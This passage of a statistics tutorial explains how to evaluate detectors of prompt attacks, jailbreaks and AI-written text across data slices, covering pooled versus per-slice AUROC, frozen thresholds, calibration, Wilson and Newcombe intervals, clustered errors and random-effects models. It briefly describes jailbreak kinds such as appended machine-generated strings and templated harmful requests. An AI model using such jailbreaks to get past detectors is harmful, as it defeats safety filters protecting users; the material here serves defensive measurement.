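When slices contain both classes, the developer can calculate an AUROC within each one or pool all the texts and calculate a single AUROC. The results can differ widely. In this invented example, the detector ranks every attack above every benign text within each slice, but all its scores are higher on emails than on chat messages:

| Slice | Attack scores | Benign scores | AUROC within the slice |
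|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Emails | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |

Pooling gives four attacks and four benign texts, or 16 pairs. The detector gets 12 right. The other four compare an attack in a chat message with a benign email, and the email always scores higher. The pooled AUROC is 0.75. In general,

pooled AUROC = Σ over g and h of (share of all positives in slice g) × (share of all negatives in slice h) × A(g, h)

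where A(g, h) is the probability that a positive from slice g scores higher than a negative from slice h. The AUROCs within slices are the terms with g = h. The more slices there are, the less those terms count. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, analyse a score that is perfect within every group but otherwise orders texts by group. With equal groups and equal base rates, its pooled AUROC is 0.75 for two groups, 0.67 for three and 0.55 for ten.

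Because of the weights, the pooled figure can also change when no score does. In a companion report, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues tested a metric that pools texts about one group with a general sample. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing the word "gay" from the test set, the metric for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The classifier seemed less biased only because the test set contained fewer of the sentences it did badly on.

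Pooling can even produce an AUROC higher than that of any slice. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer detector on breast scans from the United States and Britain. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the American test scans, 0.892 on the British ones and 0.945 on both together. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British scans but only 0.9% of the American ones, and the detector gave British scans higher scores. About 77% of the pairs in the pooled test compare a British scan with cancer to an American scan without it, so the detector could get many of them right just by recognising the country. After the researchers trained a new version with equal numbers of cancers from each country, AUROC rose to 0.861 on the American scans and 0.918 on the British ones, but the pooled figure fell to 0.920, so choosing by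 the pooled figure alone would have meant rejecting the better detector.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) concludes that pooled AUROC is unreliable for mixed data and uses a plain average over datasets. Movahhedrad and colleagues think the choice depends on the use: the average suits rankings made separately within each task, and the pooled figure suits a score that ranks all texts together. They have a point, since a prompt-attack detector with one threshold for emails and chat messages needs comparable scores for both. The average would not show whether the scores are comparable. Pooled AUROC is affected by comparability, but also by the arbitrary sizes and base rates of the slices. It is clearer to report AUROC within each slice and use error rates at a fixed threshold to detect shifted scores.

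### Frozen and re-chosen thresholds

A frozen threshold is a cut-off that the developer chooses on in-distribution data and applies unchanged to every slice. In *Confidently Wrong*, for example, Biswas (2026) set each prompt-attack detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on benign prompts from one public dataset, so that the detector flagged about 1% of them. Biswas then tested the detectors on other kinds of attack. This matches deployment, where the threshold stays the same when new kinds of text arrive.

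Estimating the percentile reliably takes many benign texts. Biswas had 399, so about four of them determined each threshold. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets a threshold only if the expected number of false positives in the data used to choose it is at least 25. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires at least 2,500 benign texts.

A threshold set for a 1% or 5% false-positive rate often misses that target elsewhere. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set thresholds for detectors of AI-written text on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming to flag 5% of human passages. On 10-token passages, a detector called Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the human ones. Its score is roughly an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more, so more human passages cross the threshold by chance. If the mean score of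 human text doesn't depend on length and the scores are roughly normal, a threshold with false-positive rate α at length n₀ has this rate at length n:

1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. A false-positive rate of 1% becomes 12.2% at a quarter of the original length. For a second detector, which uses the text's average log-probability, the mean human score fell further below the threshold on short passages. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.0%, but it also missed most of the AI-written passages.

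The alternative is to choose a new threshold on each slice, for example the one that flags 1% of that slice's benign texts. This removes the effect of any uniform shift in the scores and tests whether the classifier still ranks positives above negatives. If the detection rate falls at the frozen threshold but recovers at a new one with the same false-positive rate, the scores have shifted and the developer can repair the detector by moving the threshold. If the detection rate stays low, moving the threshold won't help.

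Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues show how much the choice matters in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). They tested jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal activity. They first set the thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then reset them on prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the results for one detector, a simple linear classifier, attached to four language models. Detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

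| Language model | Real users' benign prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, threshold reset on real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high detection rates in the third column are partly due to a threshold that was too low for real users' prompts. The threshold was also too low for slice A, where the invented detector's detection rate fell by 10 points while its false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%. Raising the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of the slice's benign texts would lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged, so the gap at an equal false-positive rate is at least 10 points and probably more.

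Choosing a new threshold for each slice is realistic only if the deployed system can recognise which slice a text belongs to. Janga and Zhan could use a separate threshold for each length because a program can count a text's tokens before classifying it. This kept the average false-positive rate at about 5% for every length, but the rate still varied by source. At 50 tokens, their log-probability detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection.

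Some researchers choose the threshold with the highest accuracy on the test set, which requires its labels. *READER* (2026) does this for the detectors it compares with its own, once with a single threshold and once with a separate threshold for each type of text. Most of these detectors are less accurate with the single threshold, which suggests that their scores are not comparable across types of text. Both versions are more favourable than a frozen threshold because they use the test labels. On one-sided slices, the frozen threshold is the only sensible option, because slice C has no benign texts on which to set a new threshold, and a new threshold on slice D would give a false-positive rate of 1% by construction.

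### The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate

AUROC gives equal weight to all pairs of positives and negatives, including those that matter only at thresholds nobody would use. A filter that blocks 40% of ordinary users' messages is useless however many attacks it catches. Many researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, usually 1%. They set the threshold so that 1% of benign texts score above it, then measure the share of positives that score above it.

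Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, report a case where the two metrics lead to opposite impressions. They trained a detector on MIRAGE, a collection of human and AI-written text from five domains, and tested it on FAID, a collection of academic writing:

| Test set | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (in-distribution) | 0.976 | 78.4% |
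| FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |

The gap is 0.056 in AUROC and 74.2 points in the detection rate. An extreme case shows how both can be true. Suppose 8% of human texts score higher than every AI-written text, and the other 92% score lower than every AI-written text. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of human texts detects no AI-written text. Shen and colleagues appear to choose the 1% threshold separately for each test set. If so, some human academic texts score at least as high as nearly all the AI-written ones, so no threshold can separate them, and a shift in scores alone can't explain the gap.

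The detection rate can also change abruptly with the threshold. One kind of jailbreak in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. With Llama-2, one detector caught 11.4% of these at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama-3, the same detector had an average AUROC of 0.962 over the twelve kinds of jailbreak. It caught 74.2% of them at a nominal false-positive rate of 5% but only 17.4% at 1%. Reports of a detection rate therefore need to include both the target false-positive rate and the rate measured on the test texts.

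At very low false-positive rates, training the same detector again can give quite different results. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Kazakh, trained one detector three times with different random seeds. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the three versions caught between 89.3% and 99.8% of in-distribution AI-written passages. With extra training texts in other scripts, the range was 32.4% to 99.7%. The detectors gave almost all AI-written passages, and a few human ones, scores just below 1, so a tiny change in the threshold moved many passages across it. A 10-point gap measured from a single training run could therefore easily be due to the seed.

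Partial AUROC is a compromise that depends less on a single threshold. It measures the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, but only up to a chosen false-positive rate. Thorat and Caines recommend it because high false-positive rates inflate the ordinary AUROC. However, it still requires examples of both classes, and it is harder to explain than "caught 4.2% of AI-written texts while flagging 1% of human ones".

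### Calibration

Some systems use the score as a probability, for example to decide which texts a person should check. This requires calibration: among texts that score about 0.8, about 80% should be positive. (Researchers also use "calibrate" for setting a threshold, and Siblini and colleagues use it for reweighting precision.) AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, so halving calibrated scores would leave it unchanged, even though texts that are 80% likely to be positive would then score 0.4.

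A change in the base rate is enough to break calibration. Suppose half the training texts are attacks and a score of 0.8 is calibrated on them, so there are four attacks for every benign text with that score. If only a tenth of texts in use are attacks, there are nine times as many benign texts per attack, and the ratio becomes four to nine. A text with a score of 0.8 then has a 4/13, or 31%, chance of being an attack. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores with the same arithmetic.

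No such formula helps when the texts themselves change. A benign email may contain the words that marked attacks in training and get a score of 0.99, and measuring how often this happens requires labelled emails. A classifier can also remain confident on unfamiliar text. Shen and colleagues tested a detector on new topics, and it scored most human texts as almost certainly AI-generated.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by sorting texts into bins by score, finding the difference between the average score and the share of positives in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. The error can be low on a slice with few attacks even when the detector gives those attacks low scores. Biswas found an error of 0.06 for a detector whose average score on the attacks was only about 0.09. The slice had 60 attacks and 778 benign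 texts, so scoring every attack at zero could have added at most 60/838, or 0.07, to the error.

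## How is a confidence interval put on the gap for one slice?

In the invented example, the 40.0-point gap on slice C is an estimate of the true gap, based on only 120 attacks, of which the detector caught 66. A confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, computed by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The actual share is the method's coverage. Several popular methods have lower coverage than stated when the test set is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%, and both are often true of slices.

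### One detection rate

The textbook interval for a rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of texts behind it (attacks for a detection rate, benign texts for a false-positive rate). The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much the measured rate would vary from sample to sample. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For slice C the standard error is 4.5 points and the interval runs from 46.1% to 63.9%.

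The textbook formula is unreliable when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. In the test by Majhi and colleagues, PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign prompts. Its measured false-positive rate is therefore 100% and the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of 100 prompts can't establish the rate exactly. The interval can also include impossible values. If a detector catches 29 of 30 attacks, the interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%.

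The Wilson interval avoids both problems by computing the standard deviation from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the measured one. It contains every rate θ for which |p̂ − θ| ≤ z · √(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96. Solving this for θ gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For PromptGuard the interval is 96.3% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains the midpoint as the rate after adding about four imaginary texts, half of them successes and half failures. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly for a small sample and hardly at all for a large one.

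Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared kinds of confidence interval in a simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 test sets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even on the smaller test sets.

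The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and coverage can be much lower at the low false-positive rates that matter for a filter. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It is 94.5% with 591 texts but 79.2% with 592, so a larger sample doesn't guarantee better coverage. The drop comes from samples with exactly one false positive, which make up about 15% of all samples. With 591 texts, the interval from such a sample ends just above 0.5%, but with 592 it ends just below, so it misses the true rate.

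There is little reason here to use the textbook interval, which is based on standard errors from the central limit theorem, because the Wilson interval is almost as easy to compute and no worse on large samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends those standard errors for evaluations of language models, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that they work well with thousands of items, but few slices have that many attacks.

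### The gap between two test sets

The in-distribution test set and the slice contain different texts, so their sampling errors are independent and the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. The simplest 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared textbook standard errors. This interval has the same faults as the textbook interval. For example, if a detector flags none of 1,000 benign texts in the in-distribution test set and none of 100 in the slice, the interval for the gap runs from 0 to 0.

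The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed building the interval from two Wilson intervals instead. Let p₁ be the in-distribution rate, with Wilson interval l₁ to u₁, and p₂ the slice's rate, with interval l₂ to u₂. Then

lower end = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper end = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The true gap is smaller than the measured one if the true in-distribution rate is lower than measured or the slice's true rate is higher, so the lower end of the interval uses the downward distance for the in-distribution rate and the upward distance for the slice's rate. The upper end uses the distances in the opposite directions.

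On slice A, the in-distribution rate of 95.0% has a Wilson interval of 93.5% to 96.2%, and the slice's rate of 85.0% has one of 81.2% to 88.2%. The lower end is 10.0 − √(1.5² + 3.2²), or 6.5 points, and the upper end is 10.0 + √(3.8² + 1.2²), or 14.0 points. The same calculation gives the other intervals:

| Test set | Detection rate, with 95% interval | Gap in detection rate (points) | Gap in false-positive rate (points) |
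|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95.0% (93.5 to 96.2) | | |
| A: new source | 85.0% (81.2 to 88.2) | 10.0 (6.5 to 14.0) | −4.0 (−6.6 to −2.1) |
| B: new style | 90.0% (85.1 to 93.4) | 5.0 (1.2 to 10.1) | −1.0 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| C: new attack type | 55.0% (46.1 to 63.6) | 40.0 (31.3 to 49.0) | undefined |
| D: attack vocabulary | undefined | undefined | −14.0 (−18.5 to −10.3) |

Slice B's gap in the false-positive rate could be zero or four points, a fivefold increase, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence that the detector works equally well on the slice. Each interval describes only one slice. An average over slices needs a different interval, and testing many slices requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

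*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) gives the exact coverage of several intervals for a difference. Newcombe's interval had acceptable coverage with 40 or more observations in each group, while the simple interval generally needed about 100. The two hardly differ on slice A, where the simple interval runs from 6.2 to 13.8, so the choice matters mainly for small slices and extreme rates.

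The common shortcut of concluding that there is a gap only if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap is too strict. Two textbook intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, but the interval for the gap excludes zero once they differ by 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is always smaller. When the standard errors are equal, the shortcut requires a difference 1.41 times as large as necessary. Suppose the detector had caught 182 of the 200 attacks in slice B. The slice's interval, 86.2% to 94.2%, would overlap the in-distribution one, but the interval for the gap would run from 0.4 to 8.9 points and exclude zero.

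### Two classifiers on the same slice

When a developer tests two detectors on the same slice, the samples are no longer independent. An attack that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose a second detector catches 78 of slice C's 120 attacks, against 66 for the first:

| | Second detector catches it | Second detector misses it |
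|---|---|---|
| First detector catches it | 60 | 6 |
| First detector misses it | 18 | 36 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 96 attacks on which the detectors agree, because they don't show which is better, and uses only the other 24. If the detectors were equally good, each of those 24 would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then happen about 2.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. With this few disagreements, the exact binomial calculation used here is the right one. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, switches to an approximation when there are 25 or more (Chandrahas, 2026).

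The second detector's advantage is 10 points. Wrongly treating the two results as independent gives an interval from −2.4 to 21.9 points. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) gives an interval for paired data that subtracts the effect of the correlation, which here is 2.0 to 17.8 points. Across thousands of settings with 10 to 100 pairs, Newcombe found average coverage of 96.7% for the best of the simple score-based versions and 85.4% for the textbook paired interval.

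The gap usually compares unpaired texts, but if a program made the slice by altering texts from the in-distribution test set, each altered text can be paired with its original. The developer can then use the paired method for the gap, counting the attacks that the detector caught only before the alteration and those it caught only after. To compare the gaps of two detectors on an ordinary slice, the developer takes the paired difference between the detectors' results on each test set. These two differences are independent, so their variances add.

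### AUROC and F1

AUROC and F1 are not simple proportions, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to them. The bootstrap works for almost any metric. It treats the test texts as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from them:

1. From the in-distribution test set, draw attacks at random with replacement, so that the same attack can come up several times, until there are as many as in the original. Do the same for the benign texts.
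2. Do this separately for the slice.
3. Compute the metric on each of the two new samples and subtract to get a gap.
4. Repeat these steps, say, 10,000 times.
5. Sort the gaps. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

Texts are drawn separately from the two test sets because the sets are independent. Drawing within each class keeps the number of attacks fixed, as it was when the developer built the slice. Otherwise the base rate would vary between samples, F1 would vary with it, and a small slice could produce samples with no attacks. If the slice is a random sample of real traffic, the number of attacks in it is due to chance, so drawing from all its texts together is more appropriate.

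The bootstrap is flexible but not very accurate on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals for F1 are systematically too narrow. In Anglin's simulations with 10% positives and 30 to 100 texts, they rarely reached even 90% coverage. To correct this, Anglin adds four imaginary texts before resampling: a caught attack, a missed attack, a flagged benign text and an unflagged benign text. This brought coverage close to 95% in almost all settings. Anglin resampled all texts together, but the same four texts can be added when resampling within each class.

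Software packages offer several bootstrap variants. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on simulated data modelled on 19 trained classifiers and 12 medical-image tasks. The "basic" variant, which mirrors the percentiles around the original estimate, usually had the worst coverage.

AUROC also has a direct formula for its standard error, DeLong's method, from 1988. The method gives each attack a value equal to the share of benign texts that score lower, and each benign text a value equal to the share of attacks that score higher. The squared standard error is the variance of the attacks' values divided by the number of attacks, plus the variance of the benign texts' values divided by the number of benign texts. In the earlier example, with attack scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and benign scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the attacks'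 values are 1, 1 and 1/2 and the benign texts' values are 2/3 and 1. The AUROC is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.24, so five texts are far too few for a useful estimate. The squared standard error of a gap between two test sets is the sum of their squared standard errors.

Both methods fail when every attack scores above every benign text. The ranking is then perfect in every resample too, so the interval has zero width, like the textbook interval at 100%. This is a practical problem for prompt-attack detectors, many of which have an in-distribution AUROC above 0.99.

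### A threshold set on few benign texts

The calculations so far treat the threshold as fixed. That is right when reporting one detector's results at a set threshold, such as 0.8, but not when reporting its detection rate "at a 1% false-positive rate", because the developer has only estimated which threshold gives 1%.

If the threshold is the fourth-highest of 399 benign scores, much as in Biswas's tests, its true false-positive rate averages 1% over repeated samples, but the middle 95% of values run from 0.3% to 2.2%. With 2,500 benign texts and the threshold at the 25th-highest score, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.4%.

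To include the uncertainty in the threshold, the developer starts each bootstrap round by resampling the benign texts used to set it and setting a new threshold on the resampled texts. The developer then applies this new threshold to both test sets in that round, because a higher threshold lowers both detection rates and part of the effect cancels out of the gap.

With only four texts above the cut-off, the bootstrap is a rough guide because it can only resample the few high scores in the data. A simpler check is to calculate the gap twice, with the cut-off at the highest benign score and then at the ninth-highest. With 399 benign texts, the cut-off that really gives a 1% false-positive rate lies between those two scores in about 96% of samples. If the gap is similar at both, uncertainty about the cut-off has little effect on it.

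### Texts that come in groups

Suppose slice C's 120 attacks come from 12 templates, each filled in with ten different harmful requests. A detector will probably catch most of a template's ten attacks or miss most of them, depending on whether it recognises the template. The slice then contains much less information than 120 unrelated attacks would. The same problem arises with many comments by one author or many passages from one document.

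Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of texts from the same group. The term is positive when the detector tends to get both right or both wrong. For a detection rate, the formula simplifies to

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √(Σ over groups of (attacks caught in the group − p̂ × size of the group)²)

Suppose the detector catches 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 attacks from the 12 templates, which again makes 66. At a rate of 55%, the expected number for each template is 5.5. The squared differences from 5.5 add up to 199, so the clustered standard error is √199/120, or 11.8 points, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary one. The 120 attacks therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 18 independent ones would.

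Anglin reduces that effective number further, to about 14 here, because 12 groups give only a rough estimate of the variance, and then puts it into the Wilson formula to get an interval. The interval for slice C's gap now runs from 18 to 64 points instead of 31 to 49, so there is still clearly a gap, but its size is far less certain.

The two standard errors can differ just as much in real evaluations. Miller compared them for Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

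Even a weak similarity within groups can widen the interval considerably when the groups are big. Anglin gives a standard approximation for the factor by which the variance grows, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. With ten texts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the interval is 38% wider.

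A bootstrap for grouped texts has to resample whole groups, as Chandrahas's library does. Anglin found that this alone was not enough with few, large groups. In simulations with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, resampling only whole groups gave 91.7% coverage, while resampling people and then texts within each person gave 94.7%. Both versions included Anglin's imaginary texts.

Whether to adjust the interval for groups depends on the claim. If the developer only wants to know how the detector does on these 12 templates, the ordinary interval is correct because the templates are not a sample from a larger set. A claim about attacks of this type in general needs the clustered interval, because new templates will appear. If every attack in a slice comes from one template, the slice can't support the general claim, since a single group can't show how much groups differ.

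### One trained model or a training method

All the intervals above describe one trained classifier. Training again could produce a different one, because chance affects, for instance, the order of the training texts and the model's starting values. André and colleagues separate uncertainty about a single trained model from uncertainty about a learning procedure, which also includes variation from random seeds, training sets and settings. They study the first kind because it applies when a trained model is put into use.

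Someone who claims that a training method reduces the gap needs the second kind of interval. In the Kazakh study described earlier, retraining the same detector could change its detection rate by tens of points. A Wilson interval for one run's rate could be narrow and correct for that detector, but it would not indicate what rate the next run would produce.

Training the classifier several times and measuring the gap each time shows how much the gap varies with the random seed. Suppose five runs have gaps of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 points on slice A. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2.2, and the standard error of the mean is 2.2/√5, or 1.0. But all five runs used the same test texts, so this figure leaves out the sampling error of those texts, which for slice A is about 1.9 points. Combining the two gives a standard error of √(1.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.1 points. The runs differ only in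 their seed, and a new training set would add further variation.

Cross-validation trains on most of the data, tests on the rest and rotates the parts. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) derives valid intervals for this method, but they cover only the average error of the particular models fitted in the rotation, with the random seeds held fixed. The paper's conditions for ordinary use also require all examples to come from one distribution. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation deliberately breaks that requirement, so a developer can't simply apply the intervals to its average score.

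### How many texts a slice needs

A developer can estimate the necessary size before collecting any texts. The usual target is an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval that excludes zero when the true gap has a given size. For a gap of δ between rates p₁ and p₂, with equally many texts in both sets, each set needs

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the normal value that corresponds to an 80% chance. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes 432 attacks in each set. If the in-distribution test set already has 1,000 attacks, the slice needs 333. Slice B, with 200, had only about a 61% chance of revealing a true gap of 5 points. Rates nearer the middle vary more, so a fall from 80% to 75% takes 1,091 attacks in each set. For texts in groups, the developer should multiply the size of the grouped set by the factor 1 + ρ(B − 1), and it is better to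 add new groups than more texts from the old ones.

If the aim is a precise estimate rather than detection, the sample size depends on how narrow the interval must be. Anglin calculates that estimating a detection rate of about 90% takes 145 attacks for an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points and 562 for plus or minus 2.5, so halving the width takes nearly four times as many attacks.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes far more benign texts. If a detector flags none of n benign texts, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its true false-positive rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a detector with true rate p flags none of n texts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 benign texts with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.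 One false positive raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% would then take about 4,700 texts. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer needs even more, about 23,500 benign texts in each set.

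## What do several slices together say about text nobody has tested?

The invented detector's detection rate fell by 10 points on slice A, by 5 on slice B and by 40 on slice C. Its developer may want to know the average gap on these three slices, or the gap to expect on a fourth slice that nobody has built. Both estimates start from the same average, 18.3 points, but the estimate for the fourth slice is much more uncertain.

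If the developer cares only about these three slices, all the uncertainty comes from the limited number of texts. Every gap uses the same in-distribution test set, so that set's sampling error doesn't average out. The variance of the average gap over K slices is

v₀ + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K²

where v₀ is the squared standard error of the in-distribution rate and v₁ to v_K are the squared standard errors of the slices' rates. The 95% interval for the average runs from 14.6 to 22.1 points, and more texts would narrow it.

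If we treat the three slices as a sample from a wider family of possible slices, the sample size is three, and the interval for the family's average gap runs from −29 to 65 points. Adding a million attacks to each slice would hardly narrow it, because the main uncertainty is how much slices differ from one another, which we can learn only by testing more slices.

### Plain mean, weighted mean and worst slice

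The plain mean gives every slice equal weight, so it depends on how the developer divides up the texts. If slice A consisted of two sources with a gap of 10 points each, counting them separately would lower the mean from 18.3 to 16.3. The mean also doesn't show how much the gaps vary, so a reader who saw only 18.3 wouldn't know that the detector misses almost half of one kind of attack.

Weighting each slice by its number of attacks gives an average gap of 13.6 points, with slice C counting least because it is the smallest. If slice C had 1,200 attacks instead of 120, the average would be 29.4. Slice sizes mostly reflect how easy the texts were to collect, so weighting slices by their expected share in real use is better if the developer can estimate it. If 60% of attacks will resemble slice A, 30% slice B and 10% slice C, the expected gap is 11.5 points.

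The worst slice matters most in security, because attackers can choose whatever works. Noise tends to make its measured gap too large. If ten slices all had a true gap of 10 points and each measurement had a standard error of 4, the largest measured gap would average about 16. But the worst of a few slices is usually milder than the worst that could exist. If true gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, the largest of six would average about 34.

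Hwang and colleagues address the second fault with a measure that extrapolates beyond the worst result:

worst error + (worst error − best error) / (N − 2)

where N is the number of domains held out in turn. In their experiments on modified image datasets, this followed the true worst-case error more closely than the average did. They include the spread because the worst result alone can favour the wrong classifier. In their example, a misleading feature agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of images, depending on the domain. A classifier that relies on this feature has a worst accuracy of 80%, so it seems better than one that uses the genuine pattern and scores 75% everywhere. It would fail in any domain where the feature stopped matching the label.

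### The random-effects model

Medical statisticians often combine trials whose results differ by more than chance, and their usual model also works for gaps. It treats each measured gap as a sum:

measured gapᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true gap over the whole family of slices, uᵢ is the difference between slice i's true gap and that average, and eᵢ is the sampling noise from the slice's finite number of texts. The model assumes that uᵢ and eᵢ are independent and normally distributed around zero. The variance of uᵢ is the between-slice variance, τ². The variance of eᵢ is sᵢ², the squared standard error of that slice's gap. (A shared in-distribution test set makes the noise terms slightly dependent, but this hardly matters if the set is large.)

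The developer can calculate each sᵢ² from its slice but has to estimate τ². With equal weights, the estimate is the variance of the measured gaps minus the average sᵢ², or zero if the result is negative. Statistical software usually estimates τ² with a more refined method, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), and weights each slice by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²).

An estimated between-slice variance of zero doesn't show that the slices are alike. In *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) describe three studies of a gene variant in juvenile arthritis. The estimated between-study variance was zero, but at the upper end of its confidence interval, real differences between the studies would account for 90% of the variation in their results.

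The Hartung-Knapp interval is a confidence interval for μ. With equal weights it is simply

mean ± t · s/√K

where s is the standard deviation of the K measured gaps and t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The value of t replaces the usual 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in s. It is 4.30 for three slices, 2.57 for six and 2.09 for twenty. With unequal weights, the method multiplies the model's standard error by √q, where q compares the observed spread of the gaps with the spread the model expects. If a few gaps happen to lie close together, q is small and the interval can be misleadingly narrow. Röver and colleagues therefore recommend replacing any q below 1 with 1, especially when there are few studies of differing precision.

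A prediction interval answers the developer's other question, about the true gap on one new slice. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the standard formula:

μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE²)

where μ̂ and τ̂² are the estimates of μ and τ², SE is the standard error of μ̂, and t now has K − 2 degrees of freedom. As the number of slices grows, SE shrinks towards zero, but τ doesn't. The confidence interval therefore narrows to a point while the prediction interval narrows only to μ ± 1.96τ.

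Higgins and colleagues show why the mean alone is not enough by comparing two sets of trials. The first contained eight real trials whose results agreed closely, and the second contained 80 invented trials whose effects varied widely in size and also differed in direction. Both sets had the same mean and standard error, so their confidence intervals were identical.

For slices A, B and C, the prediction formula uses one degree of freedom, so t is 12.7 and the interval runs from −257 to 293 points. A detection rate that starts at 95% can fall by at most 95 points or rise by at most 5, so the interval includes every possible change and is useless to the developer.

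### Hospitals held out in turn

Medical researchers use these intervals in internal-external cross-validation, which is leave-one-dataset-out with a hospital, region or study in place of each dataset. The main addition is that researchers then combine the held-out scores in a random-effects model and calculate a prediction interval for a new hospital, as de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) describe in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data sets*. De Jong and colleagues also choose a model's inputs partly by how little its performance varies between held-out groups.

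*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports reassuring results for ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which adults with covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK and held out each region in turn. AUROC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the regions, with a random-effects average of 0.76 (interval 0.75 to 0.77).

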